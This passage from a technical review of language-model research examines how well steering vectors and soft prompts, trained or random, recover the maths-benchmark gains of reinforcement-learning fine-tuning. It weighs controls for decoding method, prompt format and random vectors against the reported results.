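| | vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 97% | 42.6 | 84% |
| | all weights | 43.8 | | 46.0 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | nothing | 11.7 | | 21.5 | |
| | vector at the last layer | 14.7 | 20% | 21.6 | 1% |
| | vector at the last layer but one | 20.1 | 57% | 23.1 | 23% |
| | vector at the best single layer | 24.7 | 88% | 26.6 | 74% |
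| | vectors at every layer | 25.8 | 96% | – | |
| | all weights | 26.4 | | 28.4 | |

One entry is blank because the paper's greedy scores for Llama's all-layer vectors are identical to the sampled ones, including the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake. The score for the best single layer is also slightly inflated, because that layer was chosen from 28 or 32 by its score on the test problems.

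With sampling, vectors at every layer come within a point of full fine-tuning on both models, and no vector at a single layer matches them. With greedy decoding, vectors at several single layers of Qwen do match them. Sinii and colleagues conclude that training a single vector finds the right mechanism but can't make the model's choices certain enough. For example, if a hypothetical model gave the right token 95% probability at each of 20 important steps, sampling would choose correctly at all 20 only 36% of the time, while greedy decoding would always do so.

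#### Sampled or greedy

Decoding the untrained model greedily raises Llama's score from 11.7 to 21.5, which is 67% of the gain from full fine-tuning under sampling. For Qwen, the figure is 36%. A good part of reinforcement learning's effect on these scores comes from making the model put more probability on its most likely tokens.

The choice of starting score matters most for the weaker methods. If we compare the trained models' sampled scores with the base model's greedy score, Qwen's last-layer vector recovers 24% instead of 51%. Vectors at every layer change less, falling from 97% to 95% on Qwen and from 96% to 88% on Llama. The vector at Llama's second-to-last layer falls from 57% to below zero, because the steered model scores lower with sampling than the untrained model does with greedy decoding.

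The vectors may also recover less of the gain on harder tests, which the averages don't show. Under greedy decoding, Qwen's all-layer vectors recovered 96% of the gain on MATH-500 but about 70% on the two AIME exams together, where they scored 20.6 and full fine-tuning scored 25.0. The two exams have only 60 problems in total, so the gap is two or three problems, which is weak evidence at most. Xu and colleagues' soft prompts also recovered least on AIME.

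#### Do all layers learn the same thing?

Early and late steering vectors in Qwen seem to work differently, even though most single layers do about equally well. To test whether an early vector turns into the later ones as it passes through the network, Sinii and colleagues measured how a vector at one layer shifts the hidden states at each later layer. The shift kept a common direction across tokens, but it was soon almost at right angles to the vector that training had found for the later layer.

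Two layers of Qwen scored about 21, while their neighbours scored between 35 and 38. The researchers traced the low scores to the rescaling step at the start of a later layer, which weakened the vector's effect. Placing the vector just after that step restored the score, so a low score at one layer may be weak evidence about the information the model has there.

### A vector that mostly says "To"

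Researchers can roughly interpret a steering vector by comparing it with the vectors the model uses to score each output token. In the first paper, Sinii and colleagues made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K and had OpenAI's o3 model group the closest tokens. The vector at layer 2 was close to programming terms and proper names, the one at layer 17 to words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 to "because" and "therefore". They took this as a sign of checking followed by linking steps together. But they point out that later layers transform the vector before it affects any output. A language model asked to find themes in a list of tokens will also usually find some.

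The last layer's vector is easier to interpret because no later layer can change its effect. In the follow-up, the closest token to Qwen's last-layer vector was "To". Across 1,000 problems, Sinii and colleagues found that the vector most increased the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer, as in "To solve this problem".

The model adds the vector at every position, but the effect is concentrated at the first one because adding a fixed amount to a token's score raises its probability substantially only where the token is already plausible. If the addition multiplies the odds of "To" by 20, a 10% chance at the start of an answer becomes 69%, but a 0.01% chance in the middle of an equation becomes only 0.2%.

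They tested this by leaving out the vector and putting "To", a word with no mathematical content, at the end of the prompt. The untrained Qwen model gained 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding. This was about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain, and about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning with sampling or half with greedy decoding. The result resembles what Wang, Dravid and colleagues found when they forced Olmo to begin with "Okay".

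Llama's last-layer vector is weaker and makes "Step" more likely at the start of the answer. Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped, and under greedy decoding it worked better than the vector. The researchers think this is because the vector also disturbs later steps, where another "Step" is unwanted. When they repeated the training on a different set of problems, the vectors again made "To" and "Step" more likely.

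#### One layer earlier

The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer scores higher than the last-layer vector and passes through only one more layer, so the researchers could trace its effect there. When they made it skip that layer's attention, it kept over half of its gain. Adding it only to the queries or keys of any attention head had little effect, while adding it only to the values of one head restored the full gain.

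Changing the values in this way only adds a constant to the head's output, without choosing between tokens. If every value shifts by the same vector u and the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the output shifts by 0.6u + 0.3u + 0.1u = u, and the same holds for any weights because they sum to 1. A vector trained from the start to act after attention did at least as well (38.8 against 36.9).

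As well as "To", this vector favours line breaks, the marks that begin Python comments, and words that describe a procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest that the procedural words may stop the model from finishing too early. In Llama no single head accounted for the gain, although a vector placed after attention again did equally well.

### Moving vectors between related models

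If training mostly amplifies directions that a model already has, vectors trained on one model should also help closely related models. Sinii and colleagues swapped all-layer vectors between models of the same size and family and tested them with sampled answers on the same six benchmarks. Each percentage is the gain from the swapped vectors as a share of the gain from the model's own vectors.

| Model receiving the vectors | Alone | Vectors from the base model | Vectors from the instruction model | Vectors from the maths model |
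|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 (own) | 9.0 (38%) | 7.6 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 (94%) | 23.8 (own) | 16.6 (31%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 (36%) | 16.1 (21%) | 34.1 (own) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 (own) | 20.8 (36%) | 30.0 (74%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 (55%) | 38.9 (own) | 34.8 (−34%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 (32%) | 15.8 (5%) | 42.8 (own) |
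| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 9.2 (own) | 3.2 (28%) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 (74%) | 21.8 (own) | – |

Vectors trained on one model and used in another kept 37% of the gain on average. In all three model families, they worked better when moved from the base model to the instruction model than in the other direction. One possible reason is that a base model has to learn how to answer as well as how to reason, and vectors trained on an instruction model can leave out how to answer.

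Two of these figures deserve less weight. The −34% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a loss of one point, because the model's own vectors added only three. The 74% transfer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on the prompt template. The model started at 3.3 because the researchers gave it the base model's template, which describes a conversation in which the assistant thinks before answering. With the template from their main experiments, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, it scored 11.8 without vectors and 11.7 with the base model's vectors, though its own vectors still raised it to 26.1. At least for Llama, the base model's vectors may have been making up for an unsuitable template.

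Steering directions for other kinds of behaviour don't always work after reasoning training either. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction controlling cognitive biases in an instruction model did not transfer cleanly to a sibling model trained on a reasoning model's answers.

### Amplified or created?

In the first version of their paper, Sinii and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning "does not create fundamentally new abilities" but strengthens reasoning skills that the pretrained model already has. They argued that a vector can't add much, so if it does nearly as well as full fine-tuning, the pretrained model must already have had the skill. Their November 2025 abstract omits this claim and instead describes how few parameters the training needs.

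Their argument relies on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. The experiment doesn't test this assumption, and it isn't obviously true. For example, a unit in a feed-forward layer might output max(0, x − 1), where x is always between 0 and 1 in ordinary use. The unit then always outputs zero. A vector that adds 1 to x makes the unit output the original x, which it has never done before. Whether the vector amplifies a feature or creates one is partly a matter of definition, but what the steered network computes depends on the vector as well as the frozen weights.

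The single word "To" is better evidence, as "Okay" was for Olmo, because any gain that an opening word explains leaves less for new skills to explain. But this also makes the gain less significant. If much of it comes from opening the answer well, boxing the result and choosing tokens more decisively, the benchmark was partly measuring those habits. Matching full fine-tuning on them leaves open whether longer training could teach something a vector can't.

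The remaining gap on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could reflect such a skill, or just the need for a change to the activations that varies between tokens. Neither paper tests which it is. One test would be to check whether the base model could ever solve the problems that full fine-tuning solved and steering vectors did not.

#### A direction with no effect in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked at one specific habit, backtracking, in which a model stops and tries another approach. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They computed a steering vector instead of training one:

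1. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. The researchers ran the base model over the same text and recorded its hidden states at layer 10.
3. They averaged the hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking point and subtracted the average over the solutions in general.

Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as much as a vector taken from its own hidden states did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Adding this vector had a larger effect than adding random noise or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, and it did not work by directly raising the probability of "wait".

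But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The direction already existed in the base model, and training apparently connected it to a new behaviour, which Ward and colleagues call repurposing. Finding the direction in the base model supports the amplification view, but strengthening it there did not produce backtracking, which counts against that view. They studied only one pair of models. The direction was also often active when no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

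### Vectors computed from examples

Computing a vector from contrasting examples is also much cheaper than training one by reinforcement learning. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested how well this works on several tasks, including maths. For 160 problems from MATH-500, they collected a correct solution by GPT-5.1 and a solution by the model they wanted to steer. The simplest method averages the hidden states at one layer over each group of solutions and takes the difference:

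s = α × (average over GPT-5.1's solutions − average over the model's own)

α sets the steering strength. Another method trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and uses its weights as the steering direction. The researchers chose the layer and the strength on 60 further problems and tested on the remaining 280. They then tried the same vectors, without adjusting them, on the 2023 AMC and the 2024 AIME.

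| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 81.4 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| | text prompt | 79.3 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| | difference of averages | 83.9 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| | linear classifier | 84.3 | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 48.6 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| | text prompt | 52.1 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| | difference of averages | 46.1 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| | linear classifier | 51.8 | 27.5 | 3.3 |
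| Gemma-2-9B-it | none | 50.4 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| | text prompt | 47.9 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| | difference of averages | 50.4 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| | linear classifier | 51.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

The linear classifier scored highest of the vector methods on MATH-500 for every model, tying with another method on Gemma. Its gains were eight, nine and two problems out of 280. Each score has a standard error of two to three points, so none of these gains is clearly more than luck, especially since the classifier was the best of several methods. On Qwen3-8B, all five vector methods raised the MATH-500 score and none raised the AMC score. A method not shown in the table raised Qwen's AIME score from three problems to eight but cut Llama's from two to one.

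These gains are much smaller than the first paper's, but the starting points differ. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 48.6 before steering here. In the follow-up paper, its MATH-500 score before steering was 34.6 with sampling and 52.5 with greedy decoding. The trained vectors, tested with sampling, raised it to 57.6, which is 23 points above the sampling baseline but only five above the greedy one. Cai and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the gain from fine-tuning the vectors recover.

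Outside maths, the text prompt was usually better than the vectors. When the task was to follow a formatting rule that the question didn't mention, text prompts succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, while the best vector method succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. One rule was to end every answer with the sentence "Hope this helps!", and no vector method ever did this on any model. A vector that pushes every token in the same direction has no obvious way to indicate where the answer ends. On Llama, vectors meant to shorten the reasoning cut its length by up to 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%.

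## Control tests: random vectors, test-time soft prompts and answer format

Adding untrained vectors to a model's input can change its answers. A fair test of a soft prompt should therefore include untrained vectors of the same number and size, because any gain from them can't come from learning. The test should also start from a prompt format that suits the model, because a poor format makes it easy for any method to improve the results. Few experiments on frozen models have both controls.

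### Soft prompts fitted without correct answers

Some methods fit the vectors when the model is already in use, with no correct answers to learn from. Kang, Shi and Chen (2025), in *Model Whisper*, put 20 vectors in front of every question and tuned them on the test questions themselves. They call the method TTSV, for test-time steering vectors, although the vectors act only at the input and so are a soft prompt. Training lowers the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

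H = − Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33, and with an even split it is 0.69. Kang and colleagues assume that a model is more certain when it is using the right abilities. With the vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 74.4%, and the 1.5-billion-weight version's rose from 39.4% to 68.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 50.6% to 49.4%. They didn't test untrained vectors.

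Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, fit a new set of vectors to each problem. Their method, LTPO, works like this:

1. It adds a few placeholder tokens after the question and takes their embeddings as the starting vectors.
2. It adds random noise to the vectors and runs the question and vectors through the frozen model.
3. At each vector's position, it averages −ln p over the k most probable next tokens and treats the result as the model's confidence.
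4. It moves the vectors in the direction of the noise, further if the confidence was higher, and repeats from step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the model writes its answer with the final vectors in place.

The measure in step 3 is higher when the model is confident in one token, because the other top-k tokens then have very low probabilities and therefore large values of −ln p. With k = 10, one token at 99% and nine at 0.1% score 6.2, while ten tokens at 10% each score 2.3.

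Ye and colleagues ran a control in which they added untuned filler tokens to the prompt. The table shows the average accuracy over five maths tests.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | With untuned filler tokens | With LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.4 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.5 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.5 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

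On the larger Llama, meaningless filler tokens produced 57% of LTPO's gain. About three quarters of LTPO's remaining lead comes from solving three more AIME problems, because the average gives each 30-problem exam as much weight as the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. On the two Qwen models, the filler tokens produced no gain.

SoftCoT, another 2025 method, uses a small assistant model to generate the vectors for each question. A trained projection then converts them into the large model's input format. Ye and colleagues report that SoftCoT beat LoRA on several datasets in earlier tests. When they ran it, it scored zero on both AIME exams with all four models. They attribute this to training the projection on GSM8K, which is much easier.

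In *Soft Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) change only the first token of the answer. They add random noise to its embedding and let the model finish greedily, so each noise vector leads to one answer. The same model then compares several of these answers and writes its own, and each answer that agrees with it gets a point. Bayesian optimisation uses these scores to choose the next vector. Zhu and colleagues report more correct answers than with ordinary decoding on word problems and common-sense questions.

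The score also includes the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens, to penalise incoherent text. As written, this term would outweigh the point for agreement. A 200-token answer in which each token has 90% probability gets −21 from this term, so the search would mostly favour short, predictable answers.

### Random vectors against trained ones

In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), researchers from the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology and Seoul National University used untrained soft prompts. They computed the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in a model's embedding table, then drew every number in the new vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. These vectors, which they call Random Soft Prompts, are therefore about as large as real token embeddings but point in random directions. In the default setup, they put 10, 15 or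 20 of them right after the question.

They also reran TTSV, SoftCoT and LTPO on two instruction-following maths models, using greedy decoding and the same answer checker throughout. They averaged the scores for random vectors over five draws and the scores for the trained methods over three training runs.

| Model | Test | No vectors | Random | TTSV | SoftCoT | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
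| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
| | GSM8K | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| | GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The random vectors did about as well as the trained ones. The researchers conclude that part of a soft prompt's effect comes from simply adding vectors, whether or not they are trained. But the trained methods hardly beat the model with no added vectors. Their largest gain on MATH-500 was 1.1 points, and all three slightly lowered the GSM8K scores. The control therefore provides little evidence about where soft-prompt gains come from, though the results cast doubt on these three methods for models that already answer well. The researchers also chose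 the number of random vectors separately for each model and test, which may have slightly inflated the random-vector scores.

SoftCoT scored 17.8% on AIME when the Korean researchers trained its projection on GSM8K, as Ye and colleagues did. This also contradicts Ye and colleagues' explanation for SoftCoT's zeros. The Korean researchers used different models, specialised in maths, which may matter more than the training data.

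Random vectors can also lower a model's score. Placed before the prompt, they cut the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.75 to 76.30, averaged over five draws. With vectors placed after the question, the score was 86.73 in a single draw. The comparison with the trained methods does not include Llama. Kang and colleagues had also found Llama sensitive to the starting values of TTSV's vectors, which go before the prompt. They had to initialize the vectors from the statistics of real tokens in the data and cut the learning rate by a factor of 200.

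Outside maths, random vectors raised the scores of two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on coding tests by two to six points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's HumanEval+ score rose from 45.7 to 51.9. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge, morality and common sense, most scores changed by about a point or less.

### Early branching

The researchers explain the effect through attention. Their formula gives the share of attention that one head pays to the random vectors:

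w = L / (L + n × e^g)

L is the number of random vectors and n is the number of ordinary tokens so far. The gap g measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more attention an average ordinary token receives than an average random vector. The head's output is (1 − w) times what the ordinary tokens alone would give, plus a contribution from the random vectors, as in Petrov and colleagues' derivation for prefixes.

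If 20 random vectors follow a question of 100 tokens and there is no gap (g = 0), they get 20/120, or 17%, of the attention. Once the model has written 500 more tokens, their share falls to 3.2%, or to below 0.5% if the gap has also grown to 2. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the measured gap grew from 2.6 to 6.7 in the shallowest fifth of the layers and from 4.3 to 9.8 in the deepest fifth, but changed little in the layers between. The random vectors therefore influence the start of an answer most.

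Random vectors change how the model ranks its options for the first token. With them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gave 22% of its first-token probability to tokens outside its usual top ten. Raising the sampling temperature evens out the probabilities but can't change their order. It also cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.9% at the normal temperature of 1 to 20.8% at 2, while accuracy with random vectors at temperature 1 was 73.3%.

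This comparison puts temperature at a disadvantage, because a higher temperature affects every token, whereas the effect of the random vectors fades. So the researchers also tried starting at a high temperature and lowering it to 1 over the length of an average answer. Every schedule did worse than a constant temperature of 1, but even the mildest kept the temperature raised for hundreds of tokens. FIRE, one of the methods that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, raises the temperature for only the first token, but the researchers did not try this.

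Meaningless text may work the same way. *Nonsense Helps* reports that, on models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, putting random strings of Lorem Ipsum (pseudo-Latin filler text) before the prompt worked better than drawing more answers with the original prompt.

### Replacing what the vectors had learned

The researchers next altered the trained vectors, keeping their number and position the same. In one test they replaced all the vectors with random draws. In another they shuffled the numbers within each vector, which keeps its length but scrambles its direction. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy over three runs.

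| Model | Vectors | TTSV | LTPO | SoftCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | trained | 72.3 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| | replaced | 75.1 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| | shuffled | 71.9 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | trained | 83.6 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| | replaced | 82.1 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| | shuffled | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.7 |

Replacing the learned content did not consistently lower scores. On the larger model, it lowered the scores of TTSV and SoftCoT by more than a point each, so training may have given them a slight advantage there. But a score on 500 problems has a standard error of nearly two points.

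TTSV's vectors may have learned almost nothing. Training is supposed to lower the model's entropy, yet on the smaller model the average entropy over whole answers was 0.0864 with the trained vectors and 0.0871 with no vectors.

To check that the vectors affected the model's output, the researchers trained TTSV and SoftCoT on the smaller model with a learning rate 1,000 times higher. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 4.2% for TTSV and 30.6% for SoftCoT. The vectors can therefore affect accuracy, but this test shows only that bad ones lower it.

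### Repeated attempts

Random vectors help more when the model gets several tries, because each new draw can lead to a different reasoning path. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct generated 16 answers per problem at temperature 1. With new random vectors for every answer, Pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 36.7%, compared with 20.0% without vectors. Reusing one draw for all 16 answers gave 30.0%, the same as SoftCoT, and the best temperature setting gave 23.3%. MATH-500 left little room for improvement, and Pass@16 rose from 91.8% to 92.8%.

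With random vectors, the model solved five more of the 30 AIME problems and still solved every one it had solved without them. If the vectors made no difference, all five changes would be in the same direction about one time in 16. Some of the five gains could be luck, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

One problem asks for a list of positive integers that sum to 30, with 9 as the only mode and a median that isn't in the list. The median of an odd-length list is one of its members, so the length has to be even, and the answer comes from the list 5, 7, 9, 9. Without random vectors, three of the 16 attempts considered an even length and none succeeded. With them, six considered an even length and three succeeded. But two of those three reached the right number through partly faulty reasoning, and attempts that assumed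 an odd length also rose from six to eight.

The researchers also used random vectors to collect training data. They picked 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved at most once in four tries. Given eight more tries at each, the model solved 23.8% of them at least once without random vectors and 49.7% with them. The size of this difference is misleading, because choosing problems that the unaltered model usually fails favours any altered version. Fine-tuning on the collected solutions is a better check. It raised the model's average score on five maths tests, taken without random vectors, from 40.3% to 43.8%, while fine-tuning on the ordinary solutions raised it to 42.1%.

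### When the prompt format doesn't fit

Random vectors helped most when the prompt format was wrong for the model. Chat models are trained with a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. The researchers gave base models the same questions in two formats: plain text and a Qwen chat template that the models had not been trained to use. The last two columns show averages over five draws.

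| Model | Test | Plain text | Chat template | Template, random vectors before | Template, random vectors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 61.4 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 48.8 |
| | GSM8K | 77.9 | 37.5 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.2 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 69.4 |
| | GSM8K | 84.2 | 58.3 | 56.3 | 75.9 |

The template alone lowered accuracy by 20 to 40 points compared with plain text. With the template, random vectors raised the smaller model's MATH-500 accuracy from 34.40 to 61.56, about the same as plain text gives (61.40). In the other three rows, the better position for the vectors recovered between 68% and 86% of the loss. Which position is better depends on the model, and the researchers' explanation doesn't predict which. With plain text there was no loss to recover, and in a single draw, random vectors after the question cut the larger model's GSM8K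 score from 84.2 to 54.1.

Missing answer boxes can't account for all of the accuracy lost with the template, because the checker also accepts phrases like "the answer is" and, if there is no such phrase, the last number in the text. The model may be solving fewer problems, or failing to stop after the solution.

For TTSV, Kang and colleagues report starting scores on MATH-500 of 51.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 39.4 for the 1.5-billion-weight model, much closer to the scores with the wrong template than to those with plain text. If an unsuitable prompt caused those low scores, most of TTSV's gain came from recovering accuracy lost to that prompt. Measured from the plain-text scores, the gains would shrink from 23.4 and 29.0 points to 2.2 and 7.0.

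Baselines differ even for the same model on the same test. Without any vectors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding scored 76.9% on GSM8K in Ye and colleagues' experiments and 85.75% in the Korean experiments. LTPO's 81.3% is about four points above the first baseline and about four below the second.

### Scoring what a base model knows

A soft prompt that mainly fixes the answer format can still be useful. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare base models fairly, so that a model doesn't lose the mark for presenting a correct answer badly. In a blog post on the paper, Erkan gives the example of a GSM8K problem about seashells. The base model correctly works out that 24 × 2 / 3 = 16, but it scores zero because it then repeats the question and adds wrong answers.

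They put ten trainable vectors in front of the frozen model and trained them for 80 steps on roughly 640 examples from the benchmark's training set. For a 7-billion-weight model, the vectors contain about 0.0006% as many numbers as the model does, and training takes about a minute and a half. They kept the training short so that the vectors could learn the format but not the subject.

To check that, they measured knowledge and format separately, on seven models and seven datasets. For multiple-choice questions, knowledge accuracy is how often the model gives the right option the highest probability, whatever it would write. For open questions, a second language model checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the response. Format accuracy is the share of responses in the required form, whether or not the answer is right. During tuning, knowledge accuracy stayed flat while format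 accuracy climbed to between 90% and 100%, after about 40 steps on multiple-choice questions and 80 on open ones.

The flat line is good evidence that a short-trained soft prompt can bring out abilities the model already has. The evidence is weaker on open questions, because a response that gives several answers gets credit if one of them is right.

#### Changes in the ranking

Developers want to know which of several base models will be best after full training, before they pay for it. Erkan and colleagues ranked the base models by score and counted how many swaps of adjacent models would turn that ranking into the order of the fully trained versions. In Erkan's illustration, a ranking based on near-zero scores is about 11 swaps away, close to the average of 10.5 for a random order of seven models. When many scores are close to zero, tied models are listed alphabetically, so even a ranking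 that happens to match the final order means little. Rankings based on soft-prompted scores predicted the final order more reliably than rankings based on plain questions or on prompts with three solved examples.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for fixing software bugs. Four base models ranked in the same order when tested directly as they did after identical light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. The two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, and the researchers treat the result only as a consistency check.

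### Controls missing from other comparisons

A format control is especially important because several of the main comparisons start from low scores. In Xu and colleagues' results for IMAX, the written strategies, which are close to an untrained soft prompt, brought no clear gain, so the starting point didn't produce the improvement. But the Qwen3 base models had unusually low scores to begin with. Briefly training ten vectors, as Erkan and colleagues do, would show how much of IMAX's gain comes from answer format.

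Sinii and colleagues did not include random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, or solved examples in the prompt, in their main comparison. Their test with the single word "To" comes closest to such a control. Fan and colleagues also left untrained vectors out of their comparison. This matters most for Llama-3, because its soft prompt started from random numbers.

### Gains from longer training

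The effect of adding random vectors doesn't explain the gains from longer training with correct answers. TTSV and LTPO learn only from the model's own confidence, so their failure to beat random vectors is weak evidence about methods with better training signals. When Xu and colleagues added the same number of vectors to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH-500 scores differed by up to 14 points depending on how the vectors were trained.

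Trained soft prompts can also produce far larger gains than any random vectors have produced on a well-formatted prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained 256 vectors on the successful attempts of a model that had learned to fix software bugs through reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, the vectors raised the score of the frozen model from before reinforcement learning from 24.9% to 45.7%. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 44.1%. On maths, their soft prompt had most of its effect while the model was writing the answer, whereas the influence of random vectors fades as the answer grows.

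Their experiment with several soft prompts at once also includes a control. They trained separate prompts for maths, code, science and instruction-following on one frozen model and joined them into a single input of 1,024 vectors. When they removed one prompt, the score fell in that prompt's subject, even though 768 trained vectors remained. If any added vectors worked equally well, removing a quarter of them should not have had that effect.

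Some of the benefit carried over between subjects. The model scored 49.2% on GPQA with the science prompt alone and 57.8% with all four prompts together. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test the science prompt with random vectors added, so it isn't clear how much of the extra 8.5 points came from what the other three prompts had learned.
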